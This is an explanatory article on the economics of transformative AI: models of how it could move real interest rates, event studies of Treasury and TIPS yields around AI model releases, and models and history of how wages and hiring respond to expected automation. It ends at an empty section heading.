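In his scenario of partial automation, the labour share drops from 60% to 20%, so capital's share doubles from 40% to 80%. The return on capital, before subtracting depreciation, is capital's share of income divided by the ratio of capital to output. Savers would therefore have to double that ratio to bring the return back to its original level. That much saving would take time, so rates would probably rise for a while even if the pool of savings were very large.

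*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models AI and longer lives together. Workers in the model save for their own retirement, whereas people in the simplest version of the Ramsey rule plan as if they would live forever. Better AI raises the real interest rate by making firms want more capital, while longer lives lower it by making workers save more. Yango proves that these two effects on the return to capital have opposite signs regardless of the details of people's preferences.

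AI still raises rates in this model, but ageing offsets the rise. The improvement in AI also fades over time, so it doesn't permanently accelerate growth. In a similar model with two generations, Chow and colleagues find that slower population growth can change the level of interest rates, but each extra point of productivity growth still raises them by a point if γ = 1.

Populations also age slowly. The share of Americans aged 65 and over reached about 17% in 2022, and the US Census Bureau expects roughly 23% by 2050. A change this gradual might offset a rise in interest rates of half a percentage point, but hardly one of 28 points.

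### New things to buy

Growth can mean more of the same goods, or goods that nobody could buy before. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a January 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, quotes the writer Nicholas Decker, who argues that if goods improve a lot while their prices stay the same, a dollar will be worth more in the future than it is today. People would then save more, which would push interest rates down, so falling rates could be a sign that AI was coming.

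We can add this to the Ramsey rule. Let h be the yearly rise in the value of an extra dollar that comes from new goods, for someone whose spending stays the same. Leaving out extinction and uncertainty, the rule becomes:

r = ρ + γg − h

If γ = 1 and growth is 30%, new goods cancel the effect of growth only if h is also 30% a year. Chow and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, citing the economist Philip Trammell, who showed that new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high forever, however much people consume. In that case, fast growth would leave interest rates unchanged.

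Television is a weak example, though. Suppose one new set is as good as two old ones and costs the same as one old set. A dollar buys twice as much television as before, but the buyer already has twice as much, so any extra is worth less to them. If γ = 1, these effects cancel and the value of a dollar doesn't change. If γ = 2, it halves. Decker's conclusion would follow only if γ were below 1.

The argument works better for goods that no quantity of existing ones could replace. If people expected a drug in 2045 that would give them decades of extra healthy life, they would want to have money then. It's hard to say how many goods like this AI would produce, or how much they would cost. Decker offers no estimate, and economists can't measure h in advance.

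### A race to own capital

The model that Maresca published in 2025 points the other way. All households start out identical and know that AI might arrive in any year. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% and AI replaces all human labour. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI. If everyone else owns the average amount of capital when AI arrives, a household's share of AI labour, relative to an equal share, is:

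(own capital ÷ average capital)^λ

If λ = 0, everyone gets an equal share of AI labour and there is nothing to compete for. The model is then equivalent to Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. If λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

Capital now brings its owner the usual return plus a claim on future wages, while a bond pays only interest. If bonds paid no more than the usual return on capital, everyone would try to borrow to buy capital, so the interest rate has to rise until doing so is no longer profitable.

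Maresca took the chances of AI arriving each year from two sources: Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI, and Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. These are the interest rates in the first year of the model:

| Forecast | λ | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
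| Metaculus | 1 | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Only long-term rates rise much without the race, but with it one-year rates rise too, and under the Metaculus forecast they exceed 30-year rates. Observers can use this difference to tell the two mechanisms apart, if they can rule out central banks as the reason for high short-term rates. Once AI arrives, rates settle at about 35%.

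Households in the race begin by saving around 80% of output. Without the race, they would run down their capital for the first five to twelve years. Interest rates are high despite this saving because people who live on a fifth of output today expect to consume far more later, and under the Ramsey rule, that steep rise in consumption implies a high rate. No household gains from the race, because all of them save equally and end up with the same share.

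Maresca accepts that such high saving is unrealistic. Whether interest rates rise or fall also depends on the assumption that bonds do not count towards a household's share of AI labour. If bonds counted as much as capital, they would only have to pay the same return as capital, which falls as savings grow. The model also assumes that households can't obtain more AI labour by building more data centres or make AI arrive sooner by investing in research, either of which would make their saving less futile.

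### Why Maresca's two models disagree

In both models, AI threatens people who live on wages. In the 2025 model, everyone therefore tries to own more capital, so bonds must pay a high rate to attract buyers. In the 2026 model, households differ, and those whose demand sets bond prices expect to consume less, so they accept a low rate in return for safety.

The later model also has slower growth, 11% instead of 30%, but this alone can't explain why rates fall. With γ = 1, the Ramsey rule would still add nine percentage points to interest rates when growth rose from 2% to 11%. The assets that worried workers buy matter more. Bond yields should rise if workers rush to buy shares and fall if they rush to buy government bonds. Real households would probably buy some of both, so theory alone can't determine whether yields would rise or fall.

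### How far Halperin's reply goes

Halperin replied to Benzell that partial automation, though a big deal, was not the scenario in the paper. In Benzell and Fradkin's interview, Benzell recounted this reply as also applying to a scarce human skill.

This is a good answer to the scarce-skill model, in which the bottleneck limits growth, and to the idea that the world's savings could absorb partial automation. People would still grow old in a transformed economy, so ageing can't be ruled out by definition, but its effect is far too small to cancel such a large rise in interest rates.

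The reply is weaker against Maresca's 2026 model. Growth in that model is 11%, which is below Halperin's threshold, but AI does most human work, and it isn't obvious why the mechanism would stop working at faster growth. Chow and colleagues would have to rely on their separate arguments that growth of 30% would benefit nearly everyone or that a wealthy few would set interest rates by spending early. The reply also doesn't refute the arguments from precautionary saving and new goods. An economy can have very high average growth and still carry a serious risk of making people poorer, and one that grew by 30% a year would presumably invent many new goods.

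| Mechanism | Effect on real interest rates | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Bond buyers miss out on the gains | Down | Once they expect AI to make them poorer |
| Scarce human skill | Flat or down | As AI makes machines more plentiful, or earlier if investors expect it |
| Precautionary saving | Down, most for long bonds | While people fear a bad outcome they could survive |
| Ageing and high saving | Down, partly offsetting AI | Gradually, over decades |
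| New goods | Flat or down | Before the goods arrive, on bonds that pay out afterwards |
| Race to own capital | Up, including short-term rates | Once households expect AI, before it arrives |

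## How bond yields moved when AI models were released

If investors think AI could transform the economy, news about AI should move bond yields, and the direction of the move might show which theory best describes the bond market. Andrews and Farboodi looked for such moves around the release dates of major AI models. In the July 2026 version of their paper, long-term yields fell around releases, on average by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. By Chow and colleagues' argument, good news about AI should have raised yields.

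### Dates and windows

The study covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the labs that ranked most consistently near the top of a public leaderboard. Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS for 15 trading days before and after each release. They then repeated the analysis with 30 trading days, or about six weeks, on either side.

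These windows overlap a great deal. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so with the longer window an average trading day that year belonged to about four windows at once, and a simple average would count the same move in yields several times. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day before and after a release. Suppose two labs release models ten trading days apart. The day halfway between them comes five days after one release and five days before the other, so the regression splits that day's change in yield into three parts:

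change in yield = effect 5 days after a release + effect 5 days before a release + other news

The total change around a release is the sum of the estimated effects from the first day of the window to the last. This method fully corrects for overlapping windows only if every release affects yields in the same way, which is unlikely, since investors presumably learned more from GPT-4 than from Grok 1.5. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the method is imperfect but think it is better than ignoring the overlap.

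### Whether the fall could be chance

Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so with only 30 dates, an apparent effect could be due to chance. A *p-value* measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

Andrews and Farboodi first calculated p-values with a permutation test. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per calendar year as the real releases, and measured how yields changed around each set. If few random sets show a fall as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. But the test assumes that release dates are random within each year, which might not be true if one lab's release leads its rivals to release sooner.

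Their time-shift test, which doesn't need that assumption, keeps the release dates fixed and slides the whole record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. If yields are unrelated to releases, the true alignment should look much like the others. This test instead assumes that yields behave the same way throughout the period. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out every release after 7 July 2025. Having fewer releases makes a real effect harder to detect.

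They ran these tests on a dozen combinations of bond type and maturity, so one of them could easily look significant by luck. To correct for this, they compared the largest move in any bond around the real releases with the largest move in any bond around the random or shifted dates.

| Test | Window | Ten-year Treasury | Ten-year TIPS | All bonds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 15 days | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.039 |
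| Permutation | 30 days | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.132 |
| Time-shift | 15 days | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.080 |
| Time-shift | 30 days | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.150 |

Only one of the four corrected p-values is below 0.05. Andrews and Farboodi point out that getting a single answer from both windows requires doubling the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test. So the evidence that yields fell around releases in general is suggestive but not strong.

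### Faster and slower progress

To separate releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear. The system has to pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They classed a release as "faster" if the median forecast moved to an earlier date between 15 trading days before the release and 15 days after it, and as "slower" if it moved to a later one. This gave 17 faster releases and 13 slower ones.

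Yields fell mainly around the faster releases. In the permutation test, the corrected p-values were 0.007 with the shorter window and 0.040 with the longer one. In the time-shift test, they were 0.030 and 0.120. Yields changed little around the slower releases, and no corrected p-value there was below 0.7.

Larger changes in forecasts also tended to come with larger changes in yields. When Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far the ten-year TIPS yield moved, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.61 (a perfect match would be 1). With the 30-day window, the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

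This pattern is hard to reconcile with the interest-rate argument, under which yields should rise when AI seems closer. If faster progress lowers yields for some reason, slower progress should raise them, but yields did not rise when progress seemed slow.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases may not have been bad news overall. On a different Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 points around slower ones. This helps explain why yields did not rise after the slower releases, but not why they fell after the faster ones. The evidence is weak because the forecast had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so nearly all of the difference comes from the first year or so.

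The timing of the fall is another difficulty, because yields began to drop 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders do see models early. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But if the fall began two or three weeks ahead, there must have been either earlier leaks or a different cause.

To check for other causes, Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news. They also drew their random dates from lists of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, technology conferences and Treasury auctions. The fall in long-bond yields around faster releases remained statistically significant in each case. March 2023 was a particular concern because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single date barely changes the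 size of the fall, but leaving out certain sets of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant.

### From yields to beliefs

To work out what investors might have been thinking, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model that, much like the Ramsey rule, treats the whole economy as one person. They used TIPS to calculate forward rates for 10 to 20 years ahead, when AI's effect on growth might be fully under way. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points around an average release, compared with other dates.

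The Ramsey rule multiplies expected growth by γ, which Andrews and Farboodi set at 2, but not the yearly risk of extinction. The fall in rates could therefore mean either of two things:

- a yearly probability of an extreme outcome that is 0.098 points lower
- expected yearly consumption growth that is 0.098 ÷ 2 = 0.049 points lower

If γ were 1, the two figures would be equal. A mixture of the two changes would also fit. "Extreme outcome" here means either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters, because a bond would be useless to its owner in both cases.

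Andrews and Farboodi give little weight to uncertainty about growth as an explanation for the fall in rates. Greater uncertainty would have lowered rates most for the most distant years, but they found that rates fell by roughly the same amount across the whole ten-year range.

They also found evidence that a change in extreme risk was not the only explanation. If investors had only become less worried that money would become useless, an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS bond that pay out in the same year should have risen in price by the same proportion. Among long bonds, ordinary Treasuries rose more in price, perhaps because investors also expected less inflation, but the difference was only marginally significant.

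The totals are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the model implies that expected yearly growth fell by 1.47 percentage points, or that the yearly probability of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points. That drop in growth would eliminate most of an ordinary 2% growth forecast. Yet over roughly the same period, professional forecasters in the survey that Kishor studied raised their long-run forecast of productivity growth by half a point.

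The other reading is also implausible. A yearly probability can't fall by 2.93 percentage points unless it starts at least that high, and a yearly probability of 2.93% adds up to a 59% chance over 30 years. Investors would have had to start out thinking extinction or unlimited wealth more likely than not within 30 years, and then have lowered that estimate as AI improved.

Adding up the yield changes around releases assumes that nothing between releases pushed investors' beliefs the other way. The estimates compare release dates with other dates, so yields could have fallen around releases and recovered afterwards. But if other AI news regularly reversed the effect, release dates alone would be a misleading guide to what investors believed.

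### Open-weight models

The labs in the main sample keep their leading models closed, so customers can use them only through the labs' own services or their partners. Other developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek, publish the *weights*, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone can download and run the model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models released between November 2022 and August 2025.

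In the 15 trading days after a closed release, 30-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points, depending on the day measured. After open-weight releases, they rose by 11 to 15 basis points. The difference is highly significant, but the rise is less certain. Its p-values were between 0.04 and 0.08, and some other tests couldn't distinguish it from the general trend in yields. TIPS yields moved in the same directions by smaller amounts. The average effect across open and closed releases was close to zero.

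Björkegren calculated that Andrews and Farboodi's original results for 2023 and 2024 implied that AI releases had lowered long-term Treasury yields by 1.5 percentage points, at a time when those yields averaged around 4.25%. He called this a puzzle. If open releases push yields up about as much as closed ones push them down, the cumulative effect could be small, which would help resolve the puzzle.

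It is less clear why open and closed models should have opposite effects, since the technology is so similar. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more firms invest in AI, and those firms might need to borrow. The gains from open models might also spread more widely. If so, closed releases would fit Maresca's 2026 economic model, in which the people who price safe bonds miss out on the growth.

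Some of the release windows also overlap. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.3 the next day. The windows around these two releases cover almost the same weeks in the bond market, so they provide almost no evidence about whether closed models lower yields and open ones raise them. The estimates have to come from the few releases that were further apart.

The two papers also differ on which releases matter. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back, but such a difference is the central result of Andrews and Farboodi's 2026 version. The samples differ, and his mixes open and closed models, which might hide the pattern. Among closed models alone, he found larger falls in yields when the forecast moved closer, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi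 added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around releases that brought the forecast forward, but with weaker statistical significance. With fewer than 50 releases and many ways to divide them, one or two divisions will probably look important by chance.

### Safer government debt

So far we have treated Treasury bonds as riskless, but Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) treat them as risky in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Government debt is ultimately backed by the tax revenue left after the government has paid for everything except interest. When productivity grows faster, revenue rises with it, but most spending does not. Medicare costs, for example, depend mainly on how many people turn 65. Kung, Lustig and Paron use Congressional Budget Office estimates to calculate that for each dollar of revenue the government loses to slower growth,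 mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents.

Faster growth should therefore make the debt safer, and investors should accept a lower yield on it. This could happen even if the truly riskless rate goes up, as Chow and colleagues predict. In fact, Kung, Lustig and Paron assume that real interest rates eventually rise one-for-one with growth. They still find that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, or about 4%. If investors fully priced this in, Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points. (Later in the same article, they give the figure as 101.)

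On this account, small changes in expected growth could explain the fall in yields. Kung, Lustig and Paron cite an average fall of 9 basis points in the ten-year yield around the 17 releases in the 2025 study. If yields fall by 70 basis points for every 0.1-point rise in expected growth, each release would need to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 points, or about 0.2 points for all 17. That is much easier to believe than a 1.47-point fall in expected growth while AI improves.

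But the same sensitivity implies that if investors had raised their growth forecasts by half a point, as the professional forecasters did, the debt should have gained $6.5 trillion in value and yields should have dropped by several percentage points. Instead, long-term Treasury yields were at multiyear highs in September 2026, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). Either something much larger pushed yields up, or investors price in far less of the budget effect than this sensitivity implies.

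They may have good reason not to. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but that other effects of AI, such as longer lives that would cost the government money, could cancel more than half of the gain. Congress might also give away the extra revenue. Kung, Lustig and Paron note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

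Andrews and Farboodi used credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, to test whether AI news made the US government less likely to default. If it did, swaps on US government debt should have become cheaper, but five-year swaps showed no strong pattern around releases. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also have widened if only the government had become safer, but it did not widen around the faster releases.

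Neither test is conclusive. Good news about AI might make companies safer too, which would keep the gap steady. Investors may also worry less about default than about the government letting inflation erode its debt, which swaps don't cover. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that Treasuries have already lost some of the premium that investors used to pay for their safety. But inflation can't fully explain the fall in yields, because yields also fell on TIPS, which protect their owners against inflation.

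### How the conclusion changed

The first version of the study (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, in *Pricing Transformative AI*) covered only 2023 and 2024 releases from five labs, including DeepSeek. Yields on many bonds fell by almost 12 basis points. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors took AI's effect on growth seriously but that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about its direction.

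That version also found, unexpectedly, that yields moved by ordinary amounts around model releases but fell more often than chance would suggest. If releases brought important news, yields should have moved more than usual, sometimes up and sometimes down. This makes it harder to see each release as a shock that changed investors' view of the future.

By September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi had found that some Metaculus forecasts of AI progress moved to earlier dates around the releases. So the technology had not disappointed forecasters, and any pessimism would have had to be about its effect on the economy. Andrews and Farboodi split the releases into faster and slower ones later, when they already knew that yields had fallen in 2023 and 2024. A researcher who has seen the data can unintentionally choose the division that makes the pattern look clearest. Yields also fell around the faster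 releases of 2025, which counts in their favour, though the estimate for one year is imprecise with so few events.

In the July 2026 version, the estimated fall in the probability of an extreme outcome is 0.098 points per release, less than half the original 0.21. The two figures are not quite comparable because the later one comes from TIPS and from more distant years. Andrews and Farboodi still conclude that investors take large economic effects seriously, but they no longer say that releases may have made investors pessimistic. Lower expected growth would explain the fall in yields, but so would higher growth that makes government debt safer or growth that doesn't benefit bond buyers. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which AI enriches wealthy households, who save most of their gains and so push interest rates down.

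Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price rose unusually around the releases. This is weak evidence against Caballero's model and Maresca's, since in both of them AI news lowers yields by making shareholders richer.

The fall in yields around closed releases needs an explanation, but it does not show whether investors expect more or less growth from AI. Someone who waits for AI news to raise Treasury yields could therefore miss a change in investors' beliefs. The models released since December 2025 allow a cleaner test if researchers keep the same windows and the same division into faster and slower releases.

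## Why wages should move late, and when they move early

Someone who buys a 30-year bond has to think about the next 30 years, but an employer who pays for a week's work only has to think about that week. If the employer learns that software will be able to do the job in 2035, this week's work is still worth the same, so the employer has no reason to change the wage. This is why Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that wages would fall only once the technology existed.

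In a competitive labour market, a firm keeps hiring until one more worker would add only as much to its output as their wage. Rivals would hire away workers it paid less than that, and it would lose money by paying more. So today's wage doesn't depend on what the worker will produce in ten years. But this reasoning only works if firms can hire and dismiss people at no cost, and if news about the future doesn't change how many people want the job. Otherwise, the labour market can react to AI before AI arrives.

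### The labour share and output per worker

By definition:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

If AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 50%, output per worker has to rise by 20% to keep the average wage unchanged. If output per worker rises by 30%, the average wage goes up by about 8%.

Both numbers on the right are for the present, so expected automation can change today's average wage only if it changes how much workers produce today or how much of that output they receive.

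The average can hide large differences between workers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled three paths for the US economy up to 2030. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Workers' total pay, as a fraction of what they would have earned without AI, is then:

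0.45 × 1.32 ÷ 0.60 = 0.99

So workers as a group earn almost the same as they would without AI. But wages in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, are 11.5% lower than they would be without it, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. Almost all of this divergence comes after 2027, so wage data from 2026 would barely distinguish the extreme scenario from the modest one.

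### How wages can rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine would need to do them. As technology improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks, and people do the rest. If machines can eventually do every task, the economy reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI).

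Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also pushes wages down by moving workers into those tasks, where they compete with each other. The upward effect is stronger early on, and the downward effect is stronger later.

A small example based on their formulas shows the pattern. Take one unit of labour and ten units of capital, let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, and assume that doing more of one task is a poor replacement for another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Then:

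output = 1 ÷ (a²/10 + (1 − a)²)

wage = (output × (1 − a))²

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. Between 70% and 90%, output rises by about half while wages fall by about three-quarters. Above 91%, so few tasks need a person that a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. The labour share falls from the beginning, so in this example it gives an earlier warning than wages do.

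The example keeps the amount of capital fixed. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, people also save and invest, which raises wages by making workers scarcer relative to machines. Wages then depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
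| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

After the collapse in the 20-year scenario, the economy settles into growth of 18% a year. Wages in this model therefore lag the technology but fall before most of the extra growth happens.

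Slow automation can also eventually hurt workers if the economy depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh added such an input to the business-as-usual scenario and gave it 10% of income, wages peaked after about ten years.

Rising wages are therefore no evidence against approaching transformation, because wages rise at first both under business as usual and on the 20-year path to AGI. Rising wages do count against the idea that automation is nearly complete, but few people believe that. Strong demand today is a poor guide to demand in a few decades. In 1910, farms, transport and armies still relied on horses, but the US horse population had fallen by 85% by 1960, according to the essay *learning more from horse employment history*.

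### When computers can do all essential work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies what happens to wages in the long run if AI can do any job, given enough computing power. The paper distinguishes between work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or doing science, and work that growth doesn't depend on, such as live entertainment. As computing power grows, AI takes on every type of work that growth depends on, though people may still do some of it too.

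Wages then settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Suppose doing an engineer's job for a year would use computing power that could otherwise produce $40,000 of output. If the engineer asked for more, the firm would use computers instead. If she earned less, another firm could gain by hiring her and using its computers for something else. People who do the work that AI leaves to them earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise firms would automate their work too. Output keeps growing as people build more computers, but wages do not keep up, so the labour share falls towards zero.

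Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computing power at all. In the example above, the final wage of 1.0 is likewise no lower than the wage before any automation, but it is far below the peak of 4.7. Today's workers already benefit from a great deal of machinery, so Restrepo's result does not rule out a large fall from current wages.

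The path to that outcome depends on whether computing power or software is in short supply. If computing power is scarce, AI may be able to do a job long before firms have enough chips to make automating it worthwhile, so pay changes gradually. If chips are plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as the software works. Someone with a rare skill that AI still lacks can then earn a large premium, possibly until shortly before AI learns to do the last of their tasks and the premium suddenly disappears.

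Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the computers in the economy could together perform about 10²¹. Those computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is rough, and the estimate for computers dates from 2023, but it gives a reason to think that wages could take some years to move even after AGI arrives, because there might at first be too few computers to replace most workers.

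### The last wagon drivers

In the cases so far, wages moved only after machines could do the work. Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, studied a case in which wages seem to have moved earlier, and in the opposite direction. Teamsters hauled goods around American cities in horse-drawn wagons. By about 1910, people could see that motor trucks might replace them, although the country had only around 10,000 registered trucks. By 1920 it had just over a million.

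Learning a trade is hard to reverse, so young people care about its future as well as its current pay. If they start to avoid a trade, employers have to offer more to attract the workers they still need. Cavounidis and colleagues call this extra pay an *obsolescence rent*.

To see how large it might be, suppose that a career has two equal halves and that a safe job pays $100 a week throughout. Driving a wagon pays *w* a week, but there is a 30% chance that trucks arrive before the second half and cut the pay to $60. If a young worker can't change jobs later and values both halves equally, driving is as good as the safe job when:

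w + 0.7w + 0.3 × 60 = 200

This gives a wage of about $107, a premium of 7%. An older man who will retire before the second half would do the work for $100, so the extra $7 makes driving especially attractive to him. The wage still pays for present work, but the fear of driverless trucks raises it because fewer people are willing to do that work.

Cavounidis and colleagues counted teamsters in complete US census records. The number fell from about 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920 and 178,000 in 1930. They also linked individual men's records from one census to the next, and found that men who were 20 in 1910 were about 66% as likely to become teamsters over the following decade as men who had been 20 in 1900. The oldest workers, however, became more likely to enter the trade. This is hard to explain as ordinary decline, in which young people stop joining and older workers stay. Among general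 labourers, changes in entry depended much less on age.

They measured pay with union wage scales for 1913 to 1931 in Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco. They compared teamsters with workers who had earned similar amounts in the late 1890s, such as carpenters and painters. By 1919, teamsters' relative wages were 8.1% higher than in 1913–16, but they fell by 19.8% over the next year.

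The wage evidence is weaker than the evidence on age. The 8.1% rise is only marginally significant, most teamsters did not belong to the union, and the First World War may have increased demand for haulage. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that rail freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919, which makes a wartime boom a less likely explanation. Wages also did not start to rise until 1917, whereas the workforce had begun to age by 1910, so if both changes reflected fear of trucks, aging was the earlier indicator.

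They found a similar pattern in modern jobs. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers would take over each of 702 occupations. Between 2005 and 2019, employment in an occupation with a probability of 100% grew about 3.5% a year less than in one with a probability of zero, but weekly earnings grew about 0.4% a year more. In a narrower sample of occupations that had been growing, adjusting for workers' age, education and other characteristics reduced the earnings effect from 0.3% to 0.1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For 2013–19 alone, the effect remained 0.9% after the adjustment. Higher minimum wages might explain some of the faster earnings growth, since many of the jobs at risk, such as cashier, were badly paid.

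Someone who looked only at teamsters' pay in 1918 might have expected the trade to do well. Employment and the age of new workers help distinguish between the possible explanations.

| Cause | Pay | Employment | Young people entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing demand for the work | Up | Up | Up |
| Fear of future automation | Up | Down | Down the most |
| Automation under way | Down, or slow to change | Down | Down |

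Obsolescence rents also take time to develop. Cavounidis thinks they would not appear if AI took jobs very quickly (MacLellan 2024, *The unexpected sign that AI may soon take your job*).

The premium also depends on workers having a safer job to go to. If the alternative in the example carried the same risk as driving a wagon, a young worker would have no reason to demand more than $100. So if people expected AI to replace nearly all human work, obsolescence rents might not raise the average wage. They would show up only as pay differences between jobs that people considered more and less safe.

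### Hiring, training and career choices

Hiring can respond to expectations more directly than pay, because an employer usually spends money on a new worker before getting anything back. Suppose recruiting and training a worker costs $30,000, and the worker then produces $10,000 a year more than their wage. The employer breaks even after three years. If it expects AI to take over the job in two, it would lose $10,000 by hiring, even if AI can't yet do any of the work. But it has already paid to train its existing staff, so it has no reason to dismiss them or cut their pay. Entry-level hiring should fall first, because beginners usually need the most training.

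Hiring can also move before pay because firms are often slow to cut wages. When AI lowers the demand for labour, they employ fewer people instead. Korinek and colleagues include this in their model, and in the extreme scenario nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. In this case, hiring falls before pay but only after AI can do the work, so a fall in hiring doesn't prove that employers are looking ahead.

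Expectations could even increase hiring for a while. Cavounidis suggested to MacLellan that a strategic firm would hoard workers in occupations it expects to have trouble filling later.

Job postings record plans to hire, so they should change before employment does, though usually not long before. They reflect beliefs about the more distant future only if employers consider that future when they hire, and a German experiment suggests that employers may not. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed tax advisers, many of whom employ staff, between November 2024 and April 2025. They showed a randomly selected group of the advisers expert estimates of the share of core tasks in various jobs that computers could already do. The estimates were 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers.

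Most employers had guessed too low and raised their estimates. They also expected faster growth in revenue and profits, and were more likely to plan to train staff and use AI. But they did not change their plans for hiring and dismissals, or the vacancies they posted. They expected wages to rise only slightly.

But tax firms may be unusual. Clerks had been hard to find for years, and a national schedule largely fixes what firms can charge, so a firm that automates some work can profit by serving more clients with the same staff. The estimates also didn't include a date by which employers could do without clerks. In the hiring example above, a new worker is a bad investment because the employer expects such a date.

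In another survey, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers most often said that AI would not affect their hiring over the next two years. But more of them expected to cut entry-level hiring than the hiring of experienced staff, especially in large firms. This fits the idea of hiring as an investment, though managers might give the same answers if AI were already doing junior employees' work. The survey also recorded only whether managers expected to hire more or fewer people, not how many more or fewer.

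Students have to look further ahead than most employers. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 won't use it at work until 2030, and may then rely on it for decades. Students could therefore turn away from accounting degrees years before accountants' pay changes. But students may misjudge AI, or choose a subject because it pays well now.

Evidence is mixed on whether information about automation changes such choices. Brüll and colleagues cite one study in which workers changed their training plans after learning how much of their job could be automated, and another in which similar information had little effect on plans to retrain. They also cite a study that found disadvantaged teenagers with mentors tended to aim for occupations with a lower risk of automation.

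## What wages and hiring have shown since 2022

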